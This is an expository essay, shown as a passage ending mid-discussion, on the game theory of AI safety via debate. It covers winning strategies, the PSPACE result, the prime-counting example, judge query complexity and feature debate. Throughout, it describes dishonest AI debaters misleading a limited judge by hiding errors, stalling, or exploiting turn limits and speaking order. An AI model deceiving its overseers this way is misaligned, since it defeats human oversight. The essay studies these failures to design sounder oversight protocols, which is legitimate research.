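# Can an honest debater be guaranteed to win? Game theory of turn-by-turn debate before a limited judge

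## Debate as a game and what a guarantee of winning means

In AI safety research, debate is a game for two players and a judge. The players argue about a question that the judge could not settle alone, the judge names a winner, and whatever one player gains the other loses. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the game in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on work too hard for people to check directly. Two systems rewarded only for beating each other have a reason to look for each other's mistakes, and a person may recognise a mistake once it is pointed out, even if they would never have found it themselves. Complexity theorists had already studied a similar contest between two powerful provers before a weak verifier.

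The proposal rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as something to test in each setting. A guarantee would require more than this tendency, because the honest player would need a strategy that wins no matter what the other player does. Whether the honest player has one depends on what "having a strategy" means, and game theory offers several meanings, some much weaker than others.

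### The rules

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the two payoffs sum to zero.

Each debater chooses which answer to defend, so neither is assigned to the false side. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. A debater who switches answers midway loses. If Alice had switched from Alaska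 to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. A debate follows a single line of argument through a very large tree of possible ones.

Later formal work mostly reduces this to a yes-or-no question, with Alice stating and defending an answer and Bob attacking it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the judge's procedure turns the messages into a number V between −1 and 1. Alice receives V and Bob receives −V. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls the two roles proposer and responder. There, the proposer's loss increases whenever the judge's final label differs from the one she proposed, but the debate as a whole is measured by the number of mistakes about the true label.

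The payoffs depend only on whom the judge names the winner, not on which debater is right, so any link between winning and being right has to come from how the judge rules. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) therefore focuses on designing the rule for naming the winner, based on the idea that the party on the right side will generally have more and better arguments to choose from.

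### Solving the game from the end

When a debater's turn comes, she has seen every earlier statement. Game theorists call this perfect information, and chess has it too. A strategy is a plan that gives one choice for every position in which the player might have to move, even positions the plan itself would avoid. In an example from the textbook *Game Theory* (Bonanno, 2015), a player has three decision points that offer three, two and four choices, which makes 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 strategies. A winning strategy wins against every strategy the opponent could use.

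Take the smallest debate that shows anything. The true answer is yes, and Alice, who is honest, says yes. She can open with argument a1 or argument a2, and Bob can reply b1 or b2. Argument a1 is a good one. Argument a2 is a careless argument for the same true answer, and b2 exposes the hole in it. The judge rules as follows:

| | Bob replies b1 | Bob replies b2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice opens a1 | Alice wins | Alice wins |
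| Alice opens a2 | Alice wins | Bob wins |

Bob moves last, so we start with his move. After a1 he loses whatever he says, so we mark that position as a win for Alice. After a2 he can win by saying b2, so we mark that position as a win for Bob. Alice therefore opens with a1, which wins against every reply Bob can make.

This procedure is called backward induction, and it works on any finite game of this kind. We first mark each ending with its winner. Working back from there, we mark each position for the player to move if at least one of their moves leads to a position marked for them, and for their opponent otherwise. Because the tree is finite, the marking reaches the opening position, and the player marked there has a winning strategy. Bonanno states the theorem that in any finite two-player game with perfect information that must end in a win for one player, one of the two has a winning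 strategy. The value of the game is the payoff each side can secure under best play, which in the example is +1 for Alice.

Textbooks often credit the theorem and the method of backward induction to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, found that Zermelo did not use that method. He wanted to define exactly what a winning position is (one from which a player can force a win however the other plays) and to determine how many moves the win can take. The first proof by backward induction seems to be in von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book.

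Backward induction shows that one of the debaters can force a win, but not that it is the honest one. Let H(q, a, b) be 1 when the judge, given question q, Alice's opening a and Bob's reply b, rules for Alice, and 0 when the judge rules for Bob. Alice has a winning strategy when there is an a such that H(q, a, b) = 1 for all b. Bob has one when for every a there is a b such that H(q, a, b) = 0. Each condition is the negation of the other, so one of them must hold for any judge. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) writes longer debates the same way, with more alternations, and counts a debate as valid only if the honest side can force the correct outcome against any strategy. Whether the honest debater can do so depends on the judge, and if the judge has the wrong beliefs, the dishonest debater may be able to force a win in the same game tree.

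### What limited computing power changes

Backward induction examines every position in the game tree. If a debater could choose among a thousand sentences at each turn, a ten-turn debate would have 10^30 possible endings. A debater running on a real computer therefore has to choose its moves without searching the whole tree.

A winning strategy can sometimes be stated briefly even when the game tree is large. Bonanno describes a game in which two players take turns naming a number from 1 to 10, and whoever brings the running total to 100 or more wins. A player who must move at 89 can't reach 100 and can't stop the opponent from reaching it next. The same reasoning makes 78 a losing position, then 67, and so on down to 1. So the first player wins by opening with 1 and after that always naming 11 minus the opponent's last number, though the tree has ten thousand branches after four moves.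 Chess also has a fixed result under best play, provided its rules keep every game finite, but when Bonanno wrote in 2015 nobody knew whether that result is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. An honest debater could have a simple winning strategy, as in the number game, or could be in a game like chess, where the result of best play is unknown.

Limits on computation also make debate somewhat like a game with hidden cards. Two chess players see the same board but not each other's thoughts, and neither can work everything out. In a debate, Alice may not know whether Bob has noticed the hole in her argument. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output) from earlier turns. They expect this would make a deliberate lie trivial to discover, though perhaps still hard to refute. Debaters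 with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from this access, because they could already work out everything relevant to the game.

The theorem's proof assumes that players can use any plan. If they can use only plans that a bounded machine can run, it is also possible that neither side has a winning strategy.

### How strong a promise each concept makes

Theorists split the guarantee into two properties, depending on which answer is true. Completeness means that when Alice's claim is true, an honest Alice can win against any Bob. Soundness means that when her claim is false, an honest Bob can defeat any Alice. A useful debate needs both, since a judge who always ruled for Alice would give perfect completeness but no soundness. The example with a1 and a2 illustrates only completeness, because its true answer is yes. An example of soundness would need a question whose true answer is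 no and a winning reply for Bob to each of Alice's openings.

When chance affects the outcome, these properties are stated as probabilities. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) fixes one honest strategy for each side. When the claim is true, honest Alice must win with probability at least c, where c is above one half. When it is false, any dishonest Alice may win with probability at most s, where s is below one half. If c = 1 and s = 0, the honest side always wins. Otherwise, repeating the debate and taking the majority result improves the honest side's chances. For example, an honest debater who wins two debates in three will win the majority of three independent debates about 74 per cent of the time, and more with longer series.

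A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player gains by changing alone. By itself, this guarantees only that honesty is a best reply to the plan the opponent is actually using. In the small example, Bob has four plans, since he needs a reply to each opening, and a1 paired with any of the four is a Nash equilibrium. Two of those plans would answer a2 with b1, which is a blunder, but this doesn't affect Bob's payoff because Alice never plays a2. Backward induction excludes these two pairs. The weakness matters less in zero-sum games, because all Nash equilibria of such a game give the same payoffs, so if honest Alice wins in one equilibrium, she wins in all of them.

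A player's security strategy is the plan with the best worst-case result for that player. The worst result of a1 is a win and the worst result of a2 is a loss, so a1 is Alice's security strategy. An honest debater who follows a security strategy is guaranteed at least its worst-case result, even against an opponent who has read the plan in advance. If that result is a win, the security strategy is a winning strategy.

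A dominant strategy does at least as well as each of the player's other strategies, whatever strategy the opponent uses. The opening a1 is dominant because a2 does equally well against two of Bob's four plans and worse against the other two. If honesty is dominant, the honest side could never have done better by being dishonest. A dominant strategy can still lose if all the alternatives lose too, but writers on debate usually mean something stronger by the term. For example, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) calls honesty dominant in its protocol, meaning that, whatever the other side does, an honest Alice with a true claim always wins and an honest Bob facing a false claim wins with overwhelming probability.

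In a Stackelberg equilibrium one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the follower sees it and then chooses a best response. Guaranteeing a win for an honest leader is demanding, because her strategy has to win against an opponent who knows it. An honest follower only needs a response to one known strategy, and that response may be useless against another.

Having one strategy that beats every opponent is different from having, for each opponent, some strategy that beats it. Suppose Alice defends a false claim with a long argument that has one false step, and Bob has time to check only half of it. If Alice always puts the false step in the same half, Bob can beat her by checking that half. But no single choice of half beats both an Alice who always uses the first half and one who always uses the second. Bob could choose a half by coin toss and win half the time whatever Alice did,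 but he still wouldn't be guaranteed to win. If he had time to check both halves, doing so would beat her wherever she put the false step.

In a finite game with perfect information and no limits on the players, if Bob has a winning answer to each of Alice's plans, he also has a single strategy that beats them all. Alice has no winning strategy in that case, so by the theorem Bob must have one. When computing power is limited, as it is for any actual AI system, having a winning answer to each plan does not guarantee a single strategy that beats them all.

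In the prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a single honest strategy for Alice secures a positive expected payoff against a Bob of any size, on nearly all questions that meet the protocol's conditions. The honest Bob has no single strategy that works against every Alice. The proof constructs him by playing a given Alice repeatedly against herself, so her strategy must be fixed first. His success is also an average over questions. Li and colleagues describe this kind of soundness as technically much weaker than dominance and aim for a guarantee on each individual question.

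### The judge as algorithm and as oracle

All these definitions take the judge's rule as given, and the models represent it in two ways. Irving and colleagues model the judge as a fast algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the question. It reads the question and the debaters' statements and outputs 1 or 0. Anyone can inspect the algorithm, and a debater with enough computing power can calculate in advance how it will rule on any exchange.

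Because human judgement isn't available as code, Brown-Cohen and colleagues modelled it in 2023 as an oracle, which answers a yes-or-no question in one step without revealing how it reached the answer. The judge is a short procedure that reads the debate and asks the oracle a few questions. The oracle may be fixed, so that the same question always gets the same answer, or random, so that each query draws a fresh answer. The debaters can also query it. Their queries represent what a trained model has already learned about how people would answer, while the judge's queries represent asking an actual person, so theorists try to keep the judge's queries few.

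Some of the best-known theorems of complexity theory show that a weak verifier can check the work of one powerful, untrusted prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that these theorems are false for computations that contain a closed box, and they get around this by having two provers compete. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the older methods could extend to people, since one would need to "read the code" behind human judgement.

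The oracle also defines what "true" means in these models. The correct answer is the one that a long and careful procedure would reach if it could consult the oracle as often as it needed. An honest win is therefore a win for the answer that people would endorse after far more reflection than is feasible. The oracle cannot be wrong, because its answers are the standard of correctness. Representing a judge who makes mistakes requires a different model.

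### Having a winning strategy, playing it and learning it

Claims that "honesty wins" in debate run together three questions that can have different answers.

Whether the honest side has a winning strategy depends on the game tree and the judge, not on the debaters' abilities. Irving and colleagues prove that, with a suitable judge and debaters of unlimited computing power, the honest side has a winning strategy on a very wide class of problems.

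The papers set different standards for whether a debater of realistic power can carry out the strategy. The definition in the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues limits the running time of the honest strategies but not the dishonest opponent's computation. In their prover-estimator paper, an honest Bob should not need much more computation than the Alice he faces. Li and colleagues require that an honest Alice be able to solve every subproblem into which she breaks her claim. Irving and colleagues had already noted that debate relies on debaters of roughly equal strength, because a much stronger Alice may lie in ways that Bob cannot refute.

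Training may not find or keep the winning strategy, because a system learns only from wins and losses. The system also has to retain what it learned for use without a human judge. In the original proposal, a deployed system simply states its answer. In the 2023 paper, the debate still runs, but users trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw. The small example shows how learning can go wrong even when a winning strategy exists and is easy to play. Suppose Alice has learned to play a1, and Bob has not met a2 for so long that he no longer answers it with b2. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, but Alice can drift from a1 to the careless a2 and keep winning, and her reward will not pull her back until Bob relearns b2.

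## The case that the honest side wins under perfect play

Irving and colleagues expect two strong debaters, each playing as well as possible, to give a judge honest information far beyond what the judge could work out alone. Their reason is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Under their rules, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, however many others the opponent has made. A liar therefore has to be able to defend every argument, because the opponent chooses which one to attack. In competitive debating between people, by contrast, judges penalise a side that leaves an argument unanswered.

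They also argue that a judge can learn from one exchange about all the exchanges that could have happened. The full reason for an answer is the whole tree of points and counterpoints, which is too large for anyone to read. But each debater picks the line of argument most likely to win, so if the best attack fails, the judge has reason to think the others would have failed too. They compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur who can't evaluate a single professional move can watch two professionals play one game, count the score and conclude that the winner is probably the better player. The amateur can't be certain because professionals make mistakes. One game between perfect players would show for certain which side the starting position favours.

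Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where to go on holiday, and the judge can correctly compare any two of ten thousand destinations. Alice names one, Bob names another, and the judge picks the better of the two. If Alice names anything but the best, Bob can win by naming a better one. So under perfect play Alice names the best of the ten thousand, and the judge makes only one comparison.

Irving and colleagues prove only part of this case. Their theorem applies when the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge is a fast algorithm. The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie still has to be tested. If it holds, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, can come close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting debaters are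 about as capable as AI systems trained with no safety measures. The paper's one experiment, a game with images of handwritten digits, is too small to decide these conjectures. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy, which suggests to them that debate could be limited by the debaters' abilities and training rather than the judge's.

### Each turn adds a quantifier

The theorem builds up from the case where the judge H answers a question q with no debaters. P is the class of problems that fast algorithms, meaning those that run in polynomial time, can solve alone.

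Now let Alice make one statement, x. She wins if there is an x for which H(q, x) = 1. This gives the class NP, which contains problems whose solutions are quick to check but perhaps slow to find. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. The search may be impractical, but if Alice lists 300 names, the judge only has to look up 44,850 pairs.

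Bob now gets a reply, y. Suppose Alice claims that the largest group of people who are all friends with each other has exactly 300 members. She lists a group of 300, and Bob wins if he can list a group of 301. Her claim is true when there is an x such that, for all y, H(q, x, y) = 1. Alice's turn adds the quantifier "there is", and Bob's adds "for all". A third turn adds another "there is", a fourth adds another "for all", and each fixed number of turns corresponds to one level of the polynomial hierarchy.

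If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The time can be enormous because the algorithm can overwrite its memory. A memory of only 100 bits has 2^100 possible contents, about 10^30, and a program might pass through most of them before it stops. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a fast judge so that optimal play in such a debate gives the right answer.

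The proof takes two lines because it relies on a textbook result that every question in PSPACE has an equivalent in this alternating form. A debate about a long computation helps show why this result holds. Suppose Alice claims that a program prints "yes" after 2^100 steps. She writes down what the memory contains halfway through. Her claim now has two parts: that the program reaches this midpoint in half the steps, and that it gets from there to "yes" in the other half. Bob picks the part he disputes, and Alice gives the midpoint of that part. After 100 rounds, the remaining claim covers a single step, which the judge checks.

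If Alice's original claim is true, she gives the real midpoint each time. Both halves are true, so she has a true claim to defend whichever one Bob picks. If the original claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she invents, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. Bob picks a false half each time until he reaches a false single step. In either case, the honest side can force a win after 100 rounds, whereas a direct check would take about 10^30 steps.

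This argument requires each step of the program to have one correct outcome. If chance plays a part, as in a simulation of the weather, a dishonest Alice can choose the random events so that each step looks plausible but the final result is very improbable. Bob then has no false step to point to. The theorem still holds if the question fixes all the random events in advance, but Irving and colleagues doubt that any practical debater could learn to play that version.

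A debate of this kind can't solve problems outside PSPACE. An algorithm can do the backward induction on the whole game tree by following one line of play at a time and erasing it before starting the next. This may take exponential time, but the algorithm needs only enough memory to keep its place along one line. Polynomially long debates with a fast judge therefore solve exactly the problems in PSPACE.

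The mathematics behind the proposal dates from 1981, when Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer described alternating Turing machines, idealised computers that can branch at each step. At some branchings the machine accepts if at least one branch accepts, which corresponds to Alice choosing a move. At others it accepts only if all branches do, which corresponds to Alice needing to win whatever move Bob makes. They proved that the problems these machines solve in polynomial time are exactly those in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues based a training method for AI systems on this branching, and intended a person to make the final check.

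How much the debaters add to the judge depends on how much larger PSPACE is than P. Theorists expect it to be vastly larger, but they have not proved that the two differ at all. A proof that P differs from NP would be enough, because PSPACE contains NP. That question was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote on the Computational Complexity blog that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". If P and PSPACE were equal, a fast algorithm could solve every problem that debate can solve, without any debaters.

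Some questions take more turns to settle than a debate allows. Irving and colleagues want the honest answer to these questions to be an admission of ignorance that the debater has to defend. Suppose the question is who wins a board game, and the debate has room for 100 moves. Alice can answer that the game will go on too long to resolve. She and Bob then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the debate could settle the question; otherwise, Alice has justified her answer. Without this test, a debater could claim ignorance about anything, which would make debate useless.

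### Counting the primes up to 100

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting prime numbers. In a small example, Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25.

To defend her total she has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 26. The true count up to 50 is 15, which leaves 10 for the upper half. Suppose Alice gives the correct 15, so that she has to claim 11 for the numbers from 51 to 100. Bob disputes the upper half. There are 21 primes up to 75, so the range from 51 to 75 contains six and the range from 76 to 100 contains four. Alice says six and five, and Bob disputes the five. They continue in the same way until one number remains:

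| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51 to 100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76 to 100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89 to 100 | 3 | 2 |
| 89 to 94 | 2 | 1 |
| 89 to 91 | 2 | 1 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 91 is prime. The judge checks, finds that 91 = 7 × 13, and rules for Bob. The judge has done six additions and tested one number.

Alice could instead have claimed 16 primes up to 50 and a correct 10 above it, and Bob would have gone into the lower half. She could also have overstated one half by two and understated the other by one, giving Bob two false ranges to choose from. But the errors in the two halves always add up to the error in the total, so she can't make both halves correct while the total is wrong. If she had said 25 at the start, she could have given correct counts throughout, and any path Bob took would have ended at a number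 she had classified correctly.

The single path is good evidence here only because Bob knew which range to choose. At each of the six splits, Alice's count was wrong for one range and right for the other. If Bob had tossed a coin each time, he would have reached 91 in one debate out of 64 on average. In the other 63, he would have chosen a range where Alice's count was right, and she would have won with a false total.

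The amount of work debate saves the judge grows quickly with the size of the problem. To count the primes below 2^100, the debaters need about 100 splits, and the judge does 100 additions and checks whether one number is prime. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^50 (about 10^15) steps for the same range. The debaters still have to do that work, or something equivalent, because Alice needs the counts to state them and Bob needs them to see which one is false.

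### How much the judge has to read

The judge in the prime debate follows every move, but Irving and colleagues noticed that their theorem still holds for a judge who sees only a small window of the debate at a time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask how little the judge needs to read. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits that the judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, in a debate where the honest side can always force the correct result. The measure doesn't count the debate's length or the debaters' effort.

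Their main tool is cross-examination, in which one debater writes out an entire computation and the other points to a single mistake. The computation is a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits by a simple rule such as AND or OR. Suppose the circuit has 1,024 gates and Alice claims that it outputs 0. She writes down the value of every gate. Bob then names one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs, or the output gate if Alice has written a 1 there. The judge reads 13 bits: 10 for the number of the gate Bob names (since 2^10 = 1,024), one for the value Alice wrote for that gate, and two for the values of its inputs.

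If the output is 0 and Alice has written every value correctly, Bob has no error to name. If the output is 1 and she writes the true values, Bob names the output gate. If she instead falsifies some values, Bob names the first gate with a false value, counting forward from the inputs. That gate's inputs are correct, so the value she wrote can't follow from them. The judge therefore reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates.

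The paper also gives a protocol closer to the prime debate. The debaters work down from the output gate to one bit of the question, and the judge reads one bit for each layer of gates, plus one more. For a circuit of a million gates in a thousand layers, the judge reads 1,001 bits, compared with about 23 in cross-examination.

Cross-examination also works on the judge's own reasoning. If a fast algorithm can judge a debate on questions of n bits, that algorithm can be written as a circuit with at most n^c gates, for some constant c. After the debate, Alice writes out the judge's computation and Bob points to a gate he claims is wrong. A new judge checks only that gate, reading c·log(n) + 3 bits. By the 2018 theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a debate with a fast judge, so it also has one in which the judge reads O(log n) bits, meaning at most a constant times log n.

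The converse holds with a small adjustment. A judge who reads a·log(n) bits, choosing each one based on those already read, can reach fewer than n^a different places across all possible debates. The debaters can skip any round that the judge could never look at, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. The judge's instructions also fit into a polynomial-size table that lists where to look next, depending on the bits read so far. This table may differ for each question length, and there may be no single algorithm that produces all the tables. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use the class PSPACE/poly, in which a PSPACE algorithm also receives a polynomially long hint that depends only on the question's length. Their main theorem is that PSPACE/poly is exactly the class of problems that debate can decide with O(log n) queries.

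They conclude that a question of a million bits needs "only around 20 queries" however hard the problem is. Twenty is the logarithm of a million, and for most problems of interest it is a minimum. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must be able to reach any of the million bits, and a judge who reads only 19 bits can reach at most 524,287 places. (A judge who tosses coins and errs up to a third of the time could save at most about three bits.) The number of queries the paper proves sufficient is larger. It is log(s) + 3, where s is the size of the circuit. If the circuit has n² gates and n is a million, s is a trillion and the judge needs about 43 queries. That is still very little reading, but it is about twice the quoted figure, and Alice must already have written down a trillion values.

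It also assumes a judge whose reasoning both debaters can lay out gate by gate, which nobody can do for a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems what happens to the count when the judge is an opaque system, such as a large language model, or when the debate has to consult human values.

The formula log(s) + 3 also means that a lower bound on how many bits the judge must read gives a lower bound on circuit size. If someone proved that the judge must read at least log(n) + 6 bits for a particular problem in P, then log(s) + 3 would have to be at least log(n) + 6, so every circuit for the problem would need at least 8n gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave about 5n as the best lower bound known for any explicit problem, so proving this would have been a breakthrough in circuit theory. Their figure was right when they published it. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive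 Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026), also from February, gave about 5n for circuits without exclusive-or gates and 3.1n for circuits with every kind of two-input gate.

It no longer stands. On 25 November 2026, Daniel Weis used a theorem from OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication to prove that a certain problem in P needs more than linearly many gates. Zhou (2026) recovers the result in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* and extends it to a version of the satisfiability problem. The circuit needs at least on the order of n times a small power of log n gates, even if it may use any two-input gate. For long enough questions, this exceeds every fixed multiple of n, including 8n.

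A proof that some problem in P requires log(n) + 6 bits would therefore be a new result about debate, but it would not improve on the best known circuit lower bound. That would require the number of bits to exceed log(n) by an amount that grows roughly in proportion to log log n. The new circuit bound does not raise the number of bits a judge must read, because a problem can need very large circuits and still have a debate that a judge can decide by reading few bits. Theorists expect this of the hardest problems in PSPACE.

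### What the proofs assume

The debaters in these proofs have unlimited computing power. In the prime debate, Bob must know the true count for any range that Alice might mention, and in cross-examination he must find the one bad gate among perhaps a trillion. Neither theorem guarantees a win for an honest debater who knows that a claim is false but can't locate the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether logarithmic reading is still enough when the debaters have limited computing power.

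The judge, by contrast, can be very weak but must never make a mistake. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats judges as "limited but free of error". They still infer from the theorem that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do, and they leave it to experiments to determine whether people are above that threshold. The theorem doesn't fully support this inference, because it shows that simple checks are enough if the judge gets all of them right, but doesn't cover a judge who makes occasional mistakes.

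In the prime debate, Bob followed the error correctly through six splits, but the outcome still depended on one check, whether the judge could tell that 91 is not prime. Many people would guess that it is. A judge who did so would have ruled for Alice, who claimed 26 primes, even though Bob had played perfectly.

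## The case that an honest win depends on what the judge can learn

A judge can reason correctly and still rule for the wrong side if the debate ends before the debaters have stated enough of the facts. Suppose twelve facts bear on a question. Ten support "yes" with a weight of 1 each, and two support "no" with a weight of 3 each. The totals are 10 and 6, so the true answer is "yes". Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no", and each may state only a limited number of facts. Neither can lie, because the judge can look up any fact. The judge adds the weights shown on each side and rules "yes" only if the "yes" total is larger.

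| Facts each side may state | Weight shown for "yes" | Weight shown for "no" | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | No |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | No |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | No |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | No |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | Yes |

If each debater may state only two facts, Bob wins however well Alice plays, even though both say only true things and the judge calculates correctly. Alice can't win until each debater may state seven facts.

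### Choosing an answer and arguing for it

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) sets out a general model that covers cases like this. Both debaters see the full state of the world, which is chosen at random. They choose their answers simultaneously and then argue in turns. The judge may then make one check, such as looking up a fact, before scoring the debaters. The higher scorer's answer becomes the outcome, and the debate's error is the distance between that outcome and the truth.

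After both debaters answer, the rest of the debate is a sequential game with perfect information. Backward induction gives this game a value, so the debaters can work out in advance what each pair of answers would lead to. The answering phase is therefore a matrix game, in which Alice's possible answers are the rows, Bob's are the columns, and both choose at the same time. A coin toss decides who argues first, so the game is symmetric between them.

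Suppose that in the twelve-fact example Alice and Bob can choose their answers, and each may state two facts. If they give the same answer, they draw. If they differ, whoever says "no" wins. Saying "no" is therefore the dominant strategy for both, so two perfect players will agree on the false answer without arguing. A judge who took their agreement as a sign of truth would be misled. With seven facts each, both would say "yes" by the same reasoning.

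Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if, in every possible world, every Nash equilibrium can lead only to correct outcomes. A single equilibrium with a false outcome is enough to fail this definition. If the error is never more than ε, the debate is ε-truth-promoting. They also define a weaker version that averages the error over the possible worlds.

### Debates that reveal one feature at a time

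To find out which debates meet this standard, Kovařík and Carey study a simple version called feature debate. An infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, called features, describes the world. Each debater gives a value for some quantity, also between 0 and 1, that depends on the features. Each argument reveals one feature. After each debater has made N arguments, the judge calculates the quantity's expected value given the revealed features. The debater whose answer is closer to that value wins, and the margin is how much closer it is. The judge starts with accurate probabilities and calculates correctly.

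If the quantity depends on at most N features, feature debate is truth-promoting, because an honest debater can reveal all of them whatever the opponent does. With N + 1 relevant features, the error in the worst world can be 1, the largest possible, and for some questions the average error is one half.

Some questions have one answer that is harder to defend than the other. Suppose "yes" is right only if eleven unlikely conditions all hold, and they do. With ten turns, Alice can prove ten of the conditions, but the judge will still think the eleventh unlikely. Bob only has to avoid revealing that it holds, which he can do by filling his turns with irrelevant facts.

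On other questions the judge's opinion never settles. An example is whether an odd number of switches is on, when all of them are on but the judge expects nearly all to be off. After seeing one switch that is on, the judge is confident that the number is odd, and after seeing another, just as confident that it is even. Whoever speaks last wins, unless one debater has enough turns to show every switch.

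A debater who is losing can also stall. Kovařík and Carey construct questions with many unlikely problems, each with an equally unlikely fix, like the late passport and the expedited service in the holiday debate. Each problem Bob reveals drops the judge's estimate to 0 until Alice fixes it, which takes her at least one turn and sometimes several. She may run out of turns before she gets to the question itself.

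One suggested warning sign is a large change in the payoffs when the debaters speak in the opposite order. Such a change means that the judge's final estimate depends on who spoke last. Optimal play can then produce an error of at least half the gap between the estimates from the two orders.

The twelve-fact debate passes this test and still goes wrong. Its facts are independent evidence, so each one multiplies the odds by a fixed amount whatever else the judge has heard. Here a fact of weight 1 doubles the odds for its side, and a fact of weight 3 multiplies them by eight. If the judge starts at even odds and each debater presents two facts, the judge ends at 16 to 1 for "no", whoever spoke first. Hearing all twelve facts would put the judge at 16 to 1 for "yes".

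The judge doesn't always need every feature. Suppose each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, and the first feature can move the answer by at most half of some amount L, the next by at most a quarter, and so on. Kovařík and Carey prove that the error after N rounds is at most L divided by 2^√N, with the square root rounded down. This bound is an eighth of L after nine rounds and less than a thousandth after a hundred.

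This is consistent with the theorem of Irving and colleagues, because debaters in a feature debate can't make claims about more than one feature at a time. If there are 1,024 switches, one debater has to show all 1,024. If Alice could make claims about whole halves of the row, as in the debate about primes, ten splits would lead to a single switch, but the judge would have to accept every claim that Bob didn't dispute. Kovařík and Carey think that such high-level claims, and rules that hold debaters to them, are critical to the success of debate, but leave both out of their model.

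### What a sceptical judge can infer

The judge in feature debate treats each fact as if nobody had selected it. A judge who remembers that the debaters choose their best facts can also learn from what they leave out. Suppose the judge knows that twelve facts matter, that every weight is 1 or 3, and that each side states its strongest facts first. Alice opens with a fact of weight 1, so she has none of weight 3. Bob states two facts of weight 3, and after two turns each he may still have more. But if he has no relevant fact to state on his third turn, the judge can infer that the other ten facts are Alice's and that the totals are 10 for Alice and 6 for Bob. The judge then needs only three turns from each side instead of seven.

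This inference depends on what the judge knew beforehand. A judge who didn't know how many facts mattered would learn from the same three turns that Bob's total is 6 and Alice's is at least 3, and would have to guess the rest.

Economists have studied such inferences since the 1980s, using games in which an interested party can hide evidence but can't forge it. Koessler's *Strategic Information Transmission* (2007) gives the standard result for a single party. Suppose a restaurant has a hygiene grade from 1 to 5, which it can display or hide. A sceptical customer assumes the lowest grade consistent with what the restaurant shows, and so takes a hidden grade to be a 1. Every restaurant with a higher grade will therefore display it, and the customer learns every grade without hearing from anyone else. The proof assumes that the restaurant wants to seem better whatever its grade, and that it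 can prove its exact grade.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a second party may add nothing if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. If the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition between the parties does not generally make up for it. But if their interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the need for sophistication and prior knowledge. As Gentzkow and Kamenica describe the same work, all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known.

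Debate looks like the favourable case because the debaters' interests are completely opposed, and whichever answer is true, one of them gains if the judge learns it. Even the judge who only adds up weights gets the right answer if both sides can state everything they have. The twelve-fact debate goes wrong because it limits what they can state. Alice wants the judge to know all ten of her facts but has time for only two. Glazer and Rubinstein study a similar limit, where the judge can question only one of two witnesses.

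Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, studies parties who may not know everything. An arbitrator uses evidence submitted by a plaintiff and a defendant to decide how much compensation the defendant owes. The arbitrator can verify the evidence but not how much each party knows. A silent party may be hiding something or may have nothing to show, so the argument that every restaurant will display its grade no longer works.

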